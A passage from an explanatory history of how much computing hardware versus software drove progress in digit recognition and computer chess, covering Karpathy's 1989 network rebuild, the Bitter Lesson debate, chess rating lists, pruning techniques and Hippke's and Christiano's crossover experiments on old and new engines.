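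Training took 90 seconds on a laptop's ordinary processor, about 3,000 times faster than on the Sun. Some of the speedup came from software, because the original ran on a simulator written in Lisp and Karpathy used a modern library. A powerful data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop, probably because the network was small and processed one image at a time, which left most of the GPU idle.

Karpathy then added modern techniques one after another, keeping the training set and the network's size the same:

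| Change, added to those above | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern error measure (cross-entropy) | 23 | 4.38% |
| Modern rule for adjusting weights (AdamW) | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.59% |

The first change eliminated all errors on the training digits but did not help on the test digits, a sign that the network was memorising the training set. Most of the improvement came from the last two steps, which counteract memorisation. Karpathy judged every step on the same 2,007 test digits, so the final figure may be slightly too good. Still, mistakes fell from about 80 to about 30.

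These results show that hardware was not the only thing missing. Eighty passes would have taken about ten days on the Sun, which was feasible for LeCun's group. The same workstation could have trained a much better digit reader in 1989 if anyone had known how, so there was a hardware overhang. Extra computing power alone would not have been enough, since Karpathy found that more passes with the original method brought no substantial improvement.

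Training on 50,000 digits instead of 7,291 also reduced the error, to 2.74% with the original method and 1.25% with the modern techniques. Karpathy noted that recognising a digit would have taken no longer. Training, however, would have taken nearly three months on the Sun, because the original method made 100 passes through the larger set, about 30 times as many image presentations as in 1989. Someone would also have had to label the extra digits.

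Other modern techniques did not help at this scale. Karpathy built a tiny vision transformer, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It had about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network but could not match the convolutional network. Replacing the old activation function with ReLU made little difference by itself, though it had considerably sped up the training of larger networks. Some inventions, such as connections that skip layers, mainly help very large networks. All of these are scale-adapted software, which a researcher in 1989 could have tried and reasonably rejected.

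Karpathy concluded that further progress would have required a larger network and therefore a bigger computer. The exercise also leaves out the experiments needed to discover the techniques. LeCun's group could have completed about 120 three-day training runs a year on one workstation, while Karpathy's laptop could complete 960 in a day. Some of the software gain therefore depended on faster hardware in the intervening years. Results from a digit reader with 9,760 parameters cannot establish how much hardware and software each contributed to progress in larger networks, which later studies estimated statistically.

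### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, argues from cases like these that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use much more computing power overtakes these programs. He writes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

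Chess is one of Sutton's main examples. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov. Early vision researchers looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features. Sutton says that modern networks use none of these, only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that convolution is itself human knowledge, because people designed it so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in an image. Learning this from examples would take vastly more computation. In Brooks's view, the human work has moved to choosing each network's layout and labelling its training images. He gives the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but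 the network had no built-in way to recognise a colour under changing light.

Brooks also objects to the amount of data and money that training requires. A child can learn a new category from a few examples, while a network may need millions, and only large companies can pay for the most demanding training. He expected these problems to get worse as progress in chips slowed. Companies have since kept increasing the computing power they use, partly by buying many more chips. This weakens his prediction, though his complaint about expense still stands.

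Sutton's account of chess is too simple. Deep Blue's builders put chess knowledge ahead of extra speed before the 1997 match, and their chip beat commercial programs even without a speed advantage. Vision fits his argument better, because learned filters replaced most hand-designed ones. Even there, the results depend on scale. In 1989 convolution reduced the error from 8.1% to 5.0%, and in 2011 hand-designed contrast filters still nearly halved the error on NORB, although they made little or no difference on the other two image sets. But by 2010 a fully connected network with enough computing power and warped training images could match the best convolutional networks on MNIST. The warping also drew on human knowledge of how handwriting varies, but the researchers had put that knowledge into the data instead of the network.

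## 1997–2013: how far chess programs improved on fixed hardware

After Deep Blue, the strongest chess programs ran on ordinary personal computers, and volunteers tested hundreds of them against one another. When two programs play on the same computer with the same time limit, a faster processor cannot explain a difference in their strength. The volunteers' rating lists are therefore the best record of how much chess software improved in these years.

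### How the rating lists work

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has published its rating list since 1984. Its members play the games at home, normally in matches of 20, with two hours for the first 40 moves. SSDF tests each program against many opponents, including old ones that the program's author could not prepare for, and calculates a rating from the score and the opponents' average rating. Each rating has a margin of error at 95% confidence, and in 1995 SSDF warned readers to ignore differences of 10–20 points.

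When SSDF moves to a faster computer, a program tested on both the old and new machines gets a separate rating for each. The difference between those ratings is the hardware gain, while the software gain is the difference between two programs' ratings on the same machine.

Two later lists, CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engine Grand Tournament), adjust the thinking time instead. Under the original rules of CCRL, each tester timed a fixed version of the program Crafty on a standard task. The reference machine, a 2.4 GHz Athlon, needed 48 seconds and allowed 40 minutes for 40 moves. For any other computer,

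minutes for 40 moves = 40 × seconds on the task / 48

A computer that took 55 seconds got 46 minutes, and one that took 28 seconds got 23, so a program could examine about as many positions per move on either. CCRL later adopted a faster reference machine and cut the time to 15 minutes. Banks (2020) reports in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (8th February 2020)* that only the names of the lists changed and the ratings stayed equivalent.

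CEGT lists a program separately for each number of processors and for 32-bit and 64-bit versions. A 64-bit processor suits chess because it can store one yes-or-no fact about each of the board's 64 squares in a single number. In one update, CEGT (2009) rated Stockfish's 64-bit version 48 points above its 32-bit version.

### What breaks the comparison

SSDF originally matched its ratings to human ones through several hundred games against people, and it lowered the whole list whenever computers seemed overrated. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records cuts of about 70 points in 1989 and 100 in 2000. Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium was rated 2440 in 1995. On the same processor, it was rated 2311 in the December 2014 list, which a participant posted in Constance's discussion *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*. Comparing the 1995 figure with a new program's 2014 rating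 would therefore underestimate progress by 129 points.

Ratings also drift as new opponents join, which can hide progress when ratings come from different years' lists. Deep Rybka 3 led the list at the end of 2008 with 3238, and Komodo 5.1 led it at the end of 2013 with 3241, on the same kind of computer. Grace read this 3-point difference as five years without progress. In the 2014 list, Rybka's rating had fallen to 3194 and Komodo's had risen to 3254, so the gain within a single list is 60 points.

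Measured progress also depends on the rating formula. Kaufman points out in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that CCRL and CEGT agree at around 3500, but CCRL rates programs of strong amateur level some 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT does. Progress from that level to 3500 therefore looks 200 to 250 points smaller on CCRL. At the start of 2012, all the top programs on CEGT's list lost around 200 points at once, which Grace attributed to a change of method.

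### Null-move pruning

Alpha-beta search skips a move only when the move cannot affect the result. Null-move pruning also skips moves that are very unlikely to affect it. It works because making a move is nearly always better than passing. If White could pass and still have a position so good that Black would never allow it, White almost certainly has a real move that is at least as good as passing.

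1. The program lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid.
2. It searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth, typically two or three plies less than after a real move.
3. If the score is still high enough for a cutoff, the program takes the cutoff without trying any real moves.
4. If not, it searches the real moves as usual.

With an effective branching factor of 4 and a reduction of three plies, the test takes 1/4³, or 1/64, as much time as searching one real move to full depth. A successful test therefore saves far more time than a failed one wastes.

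The method goes wrong in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse and the player would rather pass. Zugzwang is rare in the middle game but common when few pieces remain, so programs usually switch the method off then. The reduced search can also miss a slow threat. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, dated Don Beal's original paper on the idea to about 1988 in *Hardware vs Software*, a 2008 forum debate in which he posted as bob.

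### Late-move reductions

In strong programs, the first move tried causes more than 90% of cutoffs, so moves near the end of the list seldom matter. Late-move reductions save time on them:

1. The program sorts the moves as usual and searches the first few to full depth.
2. It searches the later ones a ply or two less deeply, usually sparing captures and checks, and asks only whether they beat the best move so far.
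3. If a later move unexpectedly does, the program searches it again to full depth.

In a position with 35 moves, a program might search the first four to full depth and the other 31 two plies less deeply. With a branching factor of 4, each reduced search takes a sixteenth as much work as a full one, so the total is 4 + 31/16, or about 6 full searches instead of 35.

Unlike Bernstein's program of the 1950s, which discarded unpromising moves for good, this method can reconsider them. It still misses a quiet move whose benefit appears only beyond the reduced search depth. Tord Romstad, who wrote the program Glaurung, recalled in another part of *Hardware vs Software* that programmers had largely abandoned the method for years. When he began to recommend it, most of the people he persuaded to try it said it didn't work for them.

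### Twenty plies at two branching factors

Elsewhere in *Hardware vs Software*, the programmer Charles Roberson estimated that the effective branching factor had fallen from about 6 with plain alpha-beta search to 4 in the early 1990s and 2 by 2008. For a search of 20 plies, the last step reduces the work from

4^20 ≈ 1.1 trillion positions to 2^20 ≈ 1.05 million positions

which is a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576. At a million positions per second, the first search takes nearly 13 days and the second takes one second. In that one second, a program with a factor of 4 would finish only ten plies.

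By the earlier formula for extra depth, a faster computer also gains more plies when the factor is lower.

| Effective branching factor | Plies from doubling the speed | Plies from a thousandfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Roberson asked whether hardware had become a million times faster since 1992, and it had not. But the two 20-ply searches are not equally good, because the one that needs less computation reaches 20 plies only along lines it rates as promising. A line with three reduced moves may end four or five plies early, and a line cut off after a pass ends even earlier. Uri Blass, another programmer, objected that branching factors prove nothing, because programs that prune more play worse at the same nominal depth. Measuring the value of the pruning requires games played with equal time on equal hardware.

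### What the techniques were worth in games

Hyatt removed each technique from Crafty and played two runs of about 31,000 games with each version against the same opponents.

| Version of Crafty | Average rating | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2637 | – |
| No null-move pruning | 2595 | 42 |
| No late-move reductions | 2594 | 43 |
| Neither | 2516 | 121 |

Removing both techniques weakens a chess program by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, probably because each technique partly compensates when the other is missing.

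If a millionfold saving were equivalent to a computer a million times faster, it would be worth 20 doublings of speed, or 1,200 points at 60 points per doubling. Hyatt's 121 points equal about two doublings, or a computer four times as fast. The comparison is rough because he did not report Crafty's branching factor without the techniques, but it shows how much nominal depth can exaggerate a software gain.

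The value of late-move reductions varies from program to program. Hyatt found in *value of LMR and null-move* that they were worth about 61 points in Stockfish. Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, thought the benefit would be greater in longer games. His own match of 100 games gave 37 wins, 56 draws and 7 losses, a lead of about 108 points, but the match was so short that the uncertainty is about 45 points either way. Hyatt had tried several time limits and seen no significant difference. His result is evidence against calling late-move reductions scale-adapted software, at least on the computers of the day. It doesn't settle whether they would have helped on the much slower machines for which earlier programmers had rejected them.

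### Tuning and sharing

Hyatt also replaced Crafty's evaluation function with a plain count of material, and its rating fell by 389 points, three times the loss from removing both search techniques. Much of a good evaluation function consists of numbers, such as the penalty for a weak pawn, and programmers increasingly let computers choose them. Deep Thought's builders had fitted theirs to the moves of masters. A later method uses the program's own games:

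1. The tuning program changes all the numbers slightly at random to make one version, and makes the opposite changes for a second version.
2. The two versions play a pair of games.
3. The tuning program shifts every number a little towards the winner's values and starts again.

One pair of games provides hardly any information, so the process takes tens of thousands. Testing any small change also takes many games. For two nearly equal programs that draw a fifth of their games, the 95% margin of error is about 610/√n points after n games. The margin is 61 points after 100 games and 6 after 10,000. Hyatt had two clusters of computers and could reliably test a change within an hour. He found that many ideas that sounded good made Crafty weaker. Faster hardware therefore also contributed to the software gain, because it let programmers quickly find out which changes worked.

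Tuning belongs in the software gain because a tuned program plays better on the same computer, and leaving it out makes hardware look more important. Hyatt counted only new ideas, such as null-move pruning, as software improvements. He argued that adjusting constants leaves the software unchanged, but others in the debate disagreed.

Programmers also learned from one another's code. Robert Houdart, whose program Houdini led the ratings in 2013, said in an interview quoted by Grace that two decades earlier an author had to invent every part of a program from scratch. He credited two open-source programs, Stockfish for the way Houdini used several processors and IPPOLIT for many search and evaluation techniques. Grace looked for a burst of progress from this sharing and did not find one. Sharing may have helped weaker programs catch up more than it raised the top rating, and a list of leaders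 records only the top rating.

### Rybka and the jump of 2008

The top SSDF rating kept rising steadily by about 50 points a year until 2007. Much of the later rise came from one program, Vasik Rajlich's Rybka. In 2006 it took the lead with a rating of 2902 on a 1,200 MHz Athlon, while the previous leader was rated 2808 on the same hardware. An early version of Rybka reached 2774 on a 450 MHz processor, on which the best program of 2000 was rated about 2610. The older machines could have played far better chess with better software, so there was a hardware overhang.

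CCRL's record has two large jumps, in 2006 and 2008, both coinciding with new versions of Rybka. Twelve other changes at the top of that list are barely visible. On equivalent hardware, CCRL rated Rybka 4.1 at 3102 and Rybka 1.1, the best program of early 2006, at 2892.

SSDF's leading rating rose by about 300 points in 2008, which AI Impacts estimates put it about four years ahead of the trend. The rise came from both the arrival of Rybka 3 and SSDF's move from the Athlon to the Q6600, a computer with twice the clock speed, four processor cores instead of one and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points from the move.

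SSDF tested Rybka 3 on both machines, so its results separate the software gain from the hardware gain. In the 2014 list, the new version is 153 points stronger than the old one on the Athlon and gains another 121 from the Q6600. In September 2008, ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reported gains of 141 points from software and 161 from hardware, but the Athlon figure came from only 190 games, fewer than in the 2014 list, and had a margin of error of about 50 points.

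### Points per doubling

Grace found rules of thumb that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40. SSDF estimated in 1995 that doubling the clock speed added 70 points.

The 2014 list offers a check, because many programs have ratings on two successive machines.

| Change of computer | Programs tested on both | Average gain | Gain per doubling of clock speed |
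|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 90 MHz to Pentium 200 MHz | 5 | 80 | 69 |
| Pentium 200 MHz to K6-2 450 MHz | 5 | 69 | 59 |
| K6-2 450 MHz to Athlon 1,200 MHz | 13 | 90 | 63 |

These averages agree well with the rules of thumb, although clock speed is an imperfect measure of processor speed and individual programs gained from 34 to 135 points.

The move to the Q6600 fits less well. One doubling of speed (60 points), two doublings of processors (80) and the 64-bit system (about 30) should have added about 170 points, but the average program gained only 120. Gains may have been shrinking at higher ratings. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) reports that a much stronger program, Booot 6.5, gained only 73 points when it moved from the Q6600 to its successor, which had twice as many cores and a 50% higher clock speed.

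### Testing Grace's estimate

Grace's report covers six fields, including logic solvers, and concludes that software gains were 50–100% as large as hardware gains. Grace attributes about half of the progress in chess to hardware, which puts chess at the upper end of that range. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the finding "with low confidence".

The estimate for chess is 50 points a year minus the gain from hardware. The table shows the result for two assumptions about how many points a doubling of computing power adds and two about how often computing power doubles.

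| Points per doubling | Time to double | Hardware, points a year | Software, points a year | Software as a share of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 months | 27 | 23 | 88% |
| 40 | 24 months | 20 | 30 | 150% |
| 60 | 18 months | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 60 | 24 months | 30 | 20 | 67% |

All four rows use plausible inputs, but the highest software gain is three times the lowest, and its ratio to the hardware gain is six times as large. Only two of the four ratios fall between 50% and 100%. Hyatt's figures for Crafty, 75,000 positions per second in 1996 and 10 million on four cores in 2008, imply that speed doubled about every 20 months, which does little to narrow the range.

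Testing programs on the same machine gives a better answer because it doesn't require assuming how much a doubling of hardware speed raises a program's rating. The next table lists the leading program at each date and its rating in the 2014 list. For 1997–2001, the hardware gain is the sum of the two average gains measured above. For 2001–2008, it is Rybka 3's own gain from the Q6600.

| Period | Total rise | Hardware | Software | Software as a share of hardware |
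|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 293 | 159 | 134 | 84% |
| 2001–2008 | 480 | 121 | 359 | 297% |
| 2008–2014 | 101 | 0, same machine | 101 | – |

Grace's range fits the late 1990s but is much too low for the Rybka years. This is partly because SSDF kept its Athlon for seven years. Critics complained that its computers were out of date. But even if computing power had doubled every 18 months from 2001 to 2008, and each doubling had added 60 points, hardware would have added 280 points, fewer than the 359 from software.

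Kai Laskos reached a similar result by playing Shredder 7.04, a leading program of 2002, against much newer programs on the same computer. He allowed only a twentieth of a second per move to imitate the slower computers of Shredder's time. In *harware vs software advances*, Laskos estimated that Shredder was 566 points weaker than Houdini 1.5, a software gain of about 60 points a year over nine years, compared with 35 a year from hardware. A critic replied that Shredder was not written for modern processors, which may have exaggerated the gap.

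In Hyatt's comparison of old and new versions of Crafty, hardware contributed more than software. brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* summarises the results. The 2010 version was 360 points stronger than the mid-1990s version on the same computer, while a thousandfold speedup, at 80 points per doubling, would have added 800. The software gain was therefore only 45% of the hardware gain. But Crafty had not improved as much as its rivals. Two versions came third and fourth in a 1996 championship, and by 2010 Crafty was 200 to 300 points behind Rybka, as Hyatt acknowledged in *Final results*. Adding those points raises the software gain to between 560 and 660, or 70–83% of the hardware gain.

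The 800 points are extrapolated from the value of one doubling, which may depend on the program. In the 2008 debate, a participant named Don suggested that null-move pruning and late-move reductions, like large transposition tables, became effective only once the hardware was good enough, and asked whether to credit the hardware or the software. Another participant, michiguel, replied that the effect came from the two together and couldn't be credited to either. He proposed measuring the hardware's contribution by running the old Crafty on both an old and a new computer, then attributing the rest of the improvement to software. He added that isolating the joint effect would also require running the new program on the old computer.

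## 2020–2022: new chess engines on old computers and old engines on new ones

Between 2020 and 2022, people with a general interest in AI progress tried several versions of the test that michiguel had proposed. They ran new engines (chess programs) at the speed of old computers, and old engines at the speed of new computers. Their estimates of hardware's share of the improvement ranged from under a quarter to about two thirds.

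### Hardware overhang

Some of this interest goes back to a talk in Munich in October 2010. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined an argument by Moravec and others that computers as powerful as the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that software for human-level AI would follow within about twenty years. Critics usually disputed the second step, and Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if those critics were right.

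Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compared two cases. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level program will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so they can run few copies. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the right program. Once someone finds it, existing machines can run many copies or run it much faster. Sandberg called this spare capacity a hardware overhang and concluded that human-level AI would have more sudden effects if it came late.

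Sandberg thought better hardware had clearly helped in chess and computer vision, but software had often brought bigger jumps. He noted that a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 had not made programs radically more intelligent. That conclusion depends on how intelligence is measured, though. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, which at 60 rating points each would add 1,800 points in chess.

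Chess is well suited to measuring an overhang because new programs can run on old computers, or on modern ones slowed to the same speed. Researchers can then estimate how many years earlier a computer could have reached a given strength with the newer software, or how much less computing power it would have needed.

### Stockfish 8 on a 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs without a neural network. Hippke limited the number of positions it could examine in a game and had it play 10,000 simulated matches against older programs and slower versions of itself. Hippke then used published benchmarks to find the processor speed in MIPS for each limit and the year in which such processors appeared.

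At full speed, about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating dropped to Kasparov's level of 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. With Stockfish 8, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did with 480 special chips. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The overhang was smaller on the slower computers of the 1980s, which Hippke thought was because no algorithm can do much on such machines.

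Some of the 2020 figures seem inconsistent. The rating fell by 400 points when the speed dropped from 100,000 to a few thousand MIPS, but by only another 150 from there to 68 MIPS. Speed normally matters more on slow machines, so one would expect the second fall to be larger. Hippke also kept the memory constant, although a 1994 computer had much less. A reader later pointed out that Stockfish 8 dates from 2016. By August 2020, Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger at full speed.

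### What each halving costs

A year later, Hippke (2021) repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, counting positions per second directly because MIPS poorly predicts how fast a processor runs a chess program. Hippke started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 on the CCRL list. At that list's pace of 40 moves in 15 minutes, the program has 22.5 seconds per move, enough to search 17.5 million positions on the list's reference computer. Hippke's machine was ten times as fast, so it could play at the same level with 90 seconds for 40 moves.

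Hippke then played Stockfish 8 with 90 seconds against Stockfish 8 with 45 seconds, and kept halving the computing power in the same way:

| Positions per move | Rating | Loss from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 20 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 28 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
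| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The individual steps are unreliable. The 14 points at the top come from 100 games, too few to distinguish 14 points from zero. Hippke played 1,000 games per step in the lower half, but the losses still vary by more than chance would explain, so something in the set-up probably varied too. Averages over four steps are steadier, and show a loss of 24 points per halving at the top, 101 in the middle and 225 at the bottom.

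The usual rule of 60 or 70 points per doubling therefore holds only over part of the range. A doubling of speed adds about the same number of plies to a shallow search as to a deep one, according to the earlier formula for search depth, so if the rating gain shrinks, each extra ply must add fewer points. Ken Thompson had seen the same effect with Belle, though at much lower ratings.

The point at which the gain starts to shrink also depends on the program. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a program from 2013, the gain fell below 70 points per doubling only above four million positions per move, compared with around one million for Stockfish 8. Christiano asked in the comments whether the gain shrinks because of chess itself or because programmers tune their programs for certain speeds. Hippke replied that Stockfish's developers test most changes in very short games, with a few million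 positions per move, and that nobody tunes for much smaller searches.

### Which year's computer?

To assign years to these results, Hippke collected benchmarks of Stockfish 8 on real computers. A 386 from 1989 examined 1,000 positions per second, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200, a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 examined 127,000, and a fast home computer from 2021 examined 71 million. Hippke then revised the date of the computer the engine would need to play at Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The best programs of the day did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so better software gave a lead of about ten years.

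The 1997 date looks too late. Interpolating between the table's rows gives Stockfish 8 a rating of 2850 when it examines about 83,000 positions per move. Judging by the Pentium III's speed, a good home computer from 1997 could examine that many in about one second. The ratings in the table assume 22.5 seconds per move, so about 3,700 positions per second would be enough, and the 1995 Pentium was faster than that.

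Two uncertainties weaken the case for an earlier date. Stockfish 8 needs changes to run on very old processors, and those machines had little memory for its transposition table. A rating of 2850 against other programs may not equal a rating of 2850 against people. Hippke allowed for an error of a factor of a few in matching speeds to years, which is enough to move the date by several years.

### Christiano's crossover experiment

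A new program on an old computer is only half of a crossover experiment. In July 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for the rest. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided progress into three parts:

- better software, which would have helped on the old computers too
- bigger computers
- software that is better adapted to bigger computers

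Scale-adapted software is hard to spot in a rating list because, on a modern machine, its gains look like any other software gains. The formula for the work in a search, c × B^d, shows how such software can arise. Suppose an old program needs 4^d steps to search d plies, while a new one needs 50 × 2^d because it does more work on each position but skips more positions.

| Plies | Old program | New program | Better program |
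|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 800 | Old, by a factor of 3 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 51,200 | New, by a factor of 20 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 52 million | New, by a factor of 21,000 |

A programmer whose computer could search only four plies would have been right to reject the new method. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a similar comparison to explain why some neural networks do well only at a large scale.

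Christiano's experiment takes two programs from different periods, each among the best of its time, and measures two things:

1. how little computing power the new program needs to match the old program on the old computer
2. how much computing power the old program needs to match the new program on the new computer

Suppose the new program can match the old one with 1% of the old computer's power, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new one. Christiano would attribute a factor of 100 to software improvements that help at any scale, and the remaining factor of 100 to adaptation to bigger computers.

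The factor of 100 could be too low if programmers had stopped trying to make their engines play well on small machines. Christiano therefore suggested using whichever modern engine played best on a tiny computer. He also wanted to match the old computer's memory and to add a third engine as a check, in case one engine happened to be good at exploiting the other's weaknesses.

Opening books and endgame tables complicated the comparison because programmers often use large computers to produce them, so a new program that uses such data on an old machine still benefits from modern hardware. Hippke thought the effect was small, about 50 points for complete tables of endings with up to seven pieces, which take up 140 terabytes, and less for opening books.

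Hardware also contributes to the program itself. In the forum discussion *The future of computer chess* (Blass, Czub and Kominek, 2025), John Kominek points out that Stockfish's developers use what is in effect a supercomputer cluster to improve a program meant for desktops and phones. He concludes that nobody can fully separate the credit due to hardware from the credit due to software. A crossover experiment can control for the computer a program plays on, but not for the computers used to develop it.

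Before testing, Hippke predicted that algorithms would account for about 70% of progress over 25 years. Hippke based this on 700 points of improvement in Stockfish over eight years and 375 points from a 400-fold increase in computing power. But at the 70 points per doubling that Hippke assumed, a 400-fold increase would add about 600 points, and algorithms' share would drop to 54%. A reader also warned that the 700 points came from games between versions of Stockfish, which exaggerate improvement.

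### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested Stockfish 3 from 2013 against Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those years, the speed of a good home computer rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. In matches of at least 100 games, Hippke gave Stockfish 3 varying amounts of extra time. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play evenly. Eight times as much raised its rating by 189 points.

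The size of the full gap depends on which programs play each other. On the CCRL list, where both versions faced many other programs, Stockfish 13 was 379 points stronger. In the Stockfish team's own tests of new versions against old ones, the difference added up to 631 points, two thirds more.

Self-play probably overstates progress because two versions of a program evaluate most positions alike. The newer version finds everything the older one finds and a little more, so it can exploit the same mistakes repeatedly. An unrelated opponent makes different mistakes and may have chess knowledge that both versions lack. Hippke's table of halvings may exaggerate the value of speed for the same reason, since it also comes largely from matches between copies of one program.

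Hippke divided 189 by 631 and by 379 and concluded that computing power explained 30–50% of progress. But 379 points is only the gap between the programs on equal hardware. It does not include the gain from the faster computer, which has to be part of the total. If the gap between the programs is the same on both computers, the four combinations have these ratings, counted from the old program on the old computer:

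| | 2013 computer | 2021 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | 0 | 189 |
| Stockfish 13 | 379 | 568 |

Total progress is then 568 points, and hardware accounts for 189 of them, or one third. Using the self-play gap of 631 points instead, the total is 820 and hardware's share is 23%. The 23% figure may be more consistent, since the 189 points also came from matches between versions of Stockfish.

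Counting doublings avoids this difficulty because it only requires finding the point at which the two programs score equally. The faster computer was worth three doublings and the newer program five. Hardware therefore accounted for three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

Converting rating points into computing power by a fixed rule is less reliable than measuring the equivalence directly. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures Stockfish's progress by treating a gain of E points as equivalent to multiplying computing power by e^(E/143), or about 99 points per doubling. By this rule, 631 points equal a factor of 82 and 379 points a factor of 14. Hippke directly measured a factor of 32, which is between the two.

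Hippke also ran the test in reverse, slowing Stockfish 13 until it played evenly with Stockfish 3. The slowdown needed was about 27-fold, close to the 32-fold speedup the old program had needed. If the newer software had been adapted to bigger computers, the two factors would have differed more, but the reverse test consisted of only ten games. All the tests used games of 30 seconds or less, so the results may not apply to tournament play.

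### Rebel on a modern computer

Eight years is a short period, and Christiano had asked for a program from before 2000. Hippke first considered Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, but its early versions could not communicate with modern testing software. Hippke chose Rebel 6.0 instead, and it lost all 1,000 games of the first match against Stockfish. A program that loses every game could be 1,000 or 2,000 points weaker, so this match set no upper limit on the difference in strength.

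A longer match on rented servers gave a usable estimate. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 points (±63) behind Stockfish 13. Stockfish's rating at that speed was 3630, so Rebel's was 2689. The Swedish list had rated Rebel at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Hippke therefore attributed 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern computer to hardware, which was about 200 times as fast. Hardware thus accounted for 23% of the gain and software for 77%.

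This calculation mixes two rating lists and two dates. Genius 3.0's rating fell by 129 points between the Swedish lists of 1995 and 2014. If Rebel's old rating was too high by the same amount, the faster computer added 403 of the 1,344 points, or 30%.

Hippke's table of halvings also shows roughly how much a newer program gains from the same increase in computing power. Stockfish 8 gained about 430 points between 90,000 and 17.5 million positions per move, well above Rebel's 274 but close to the corrected figure of 403. With errors of this size, the comparison is not clear evidence that Stockfish 8 depended more on a big computer than Rebel did. Neural-network programs are a better example of scale-adapted software. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, though such programs can beat the older kind on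 fast hardware.

### Why the target changes the answer

Christiano later compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship. He avoided newer versions of Stockfish because their neural evaluation functions take a lot of computing power to train, and he wanted to count only the power used during play. He estimated that a team with modern software could have won the championship using about a fiftieth of Fritz's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of Fritz's computing power by a factor of well over 1,000.

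Software contributed about 5.6 doublings and hardware at least 10, so hardware contributed almost twice as much or more. But Christiano pointed out that software matters far more if the target is modern strength, because no realistic amount of computing power would bring the old program up to that level.

Diminishing returns explain the reversal. Suppose an old and a new program both start on a very slow machine, and each gains 100 points for each of the first five doublings of computing power and 20 points for each later doubling. Suppose also that the new program is always 200 points stronger on the same hardware.

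| Doublings of computing power | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 500 |
| 5 (old computer) | 500 | 700 |
| 10 (new computer) | 600 | 800 |
| 20 | 800 | 1,000 |

The old program reaches 500 points on the old computer. The new program reaches 500 with three doublings instead of five, a software gain of a factor of 4. The new program reaches 800 points on the new computer. The old program would need 20 doublings to match that, ten more than the new computer provides, so the software gain is a factor of 1,024. The new computer is 32 times as fast as the old one, so hardware looks more important than software when the target is 500 points, but less important when it is 800.

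In this example, the new program leads by 200 points at every speed, so it is not adapted to big computers. Christiano's method would still attribute the difference between 4 and 1,024 to adaptation. Rating points give a better test, because software adapted to big computers should have a larger lead on the new computer than on the old one. This test requires rating all four combinations of program and computer against the same group of opponents. In the comments, Christiano asked for ratings of both programs across a range of speeds, which would supply these four ratings.

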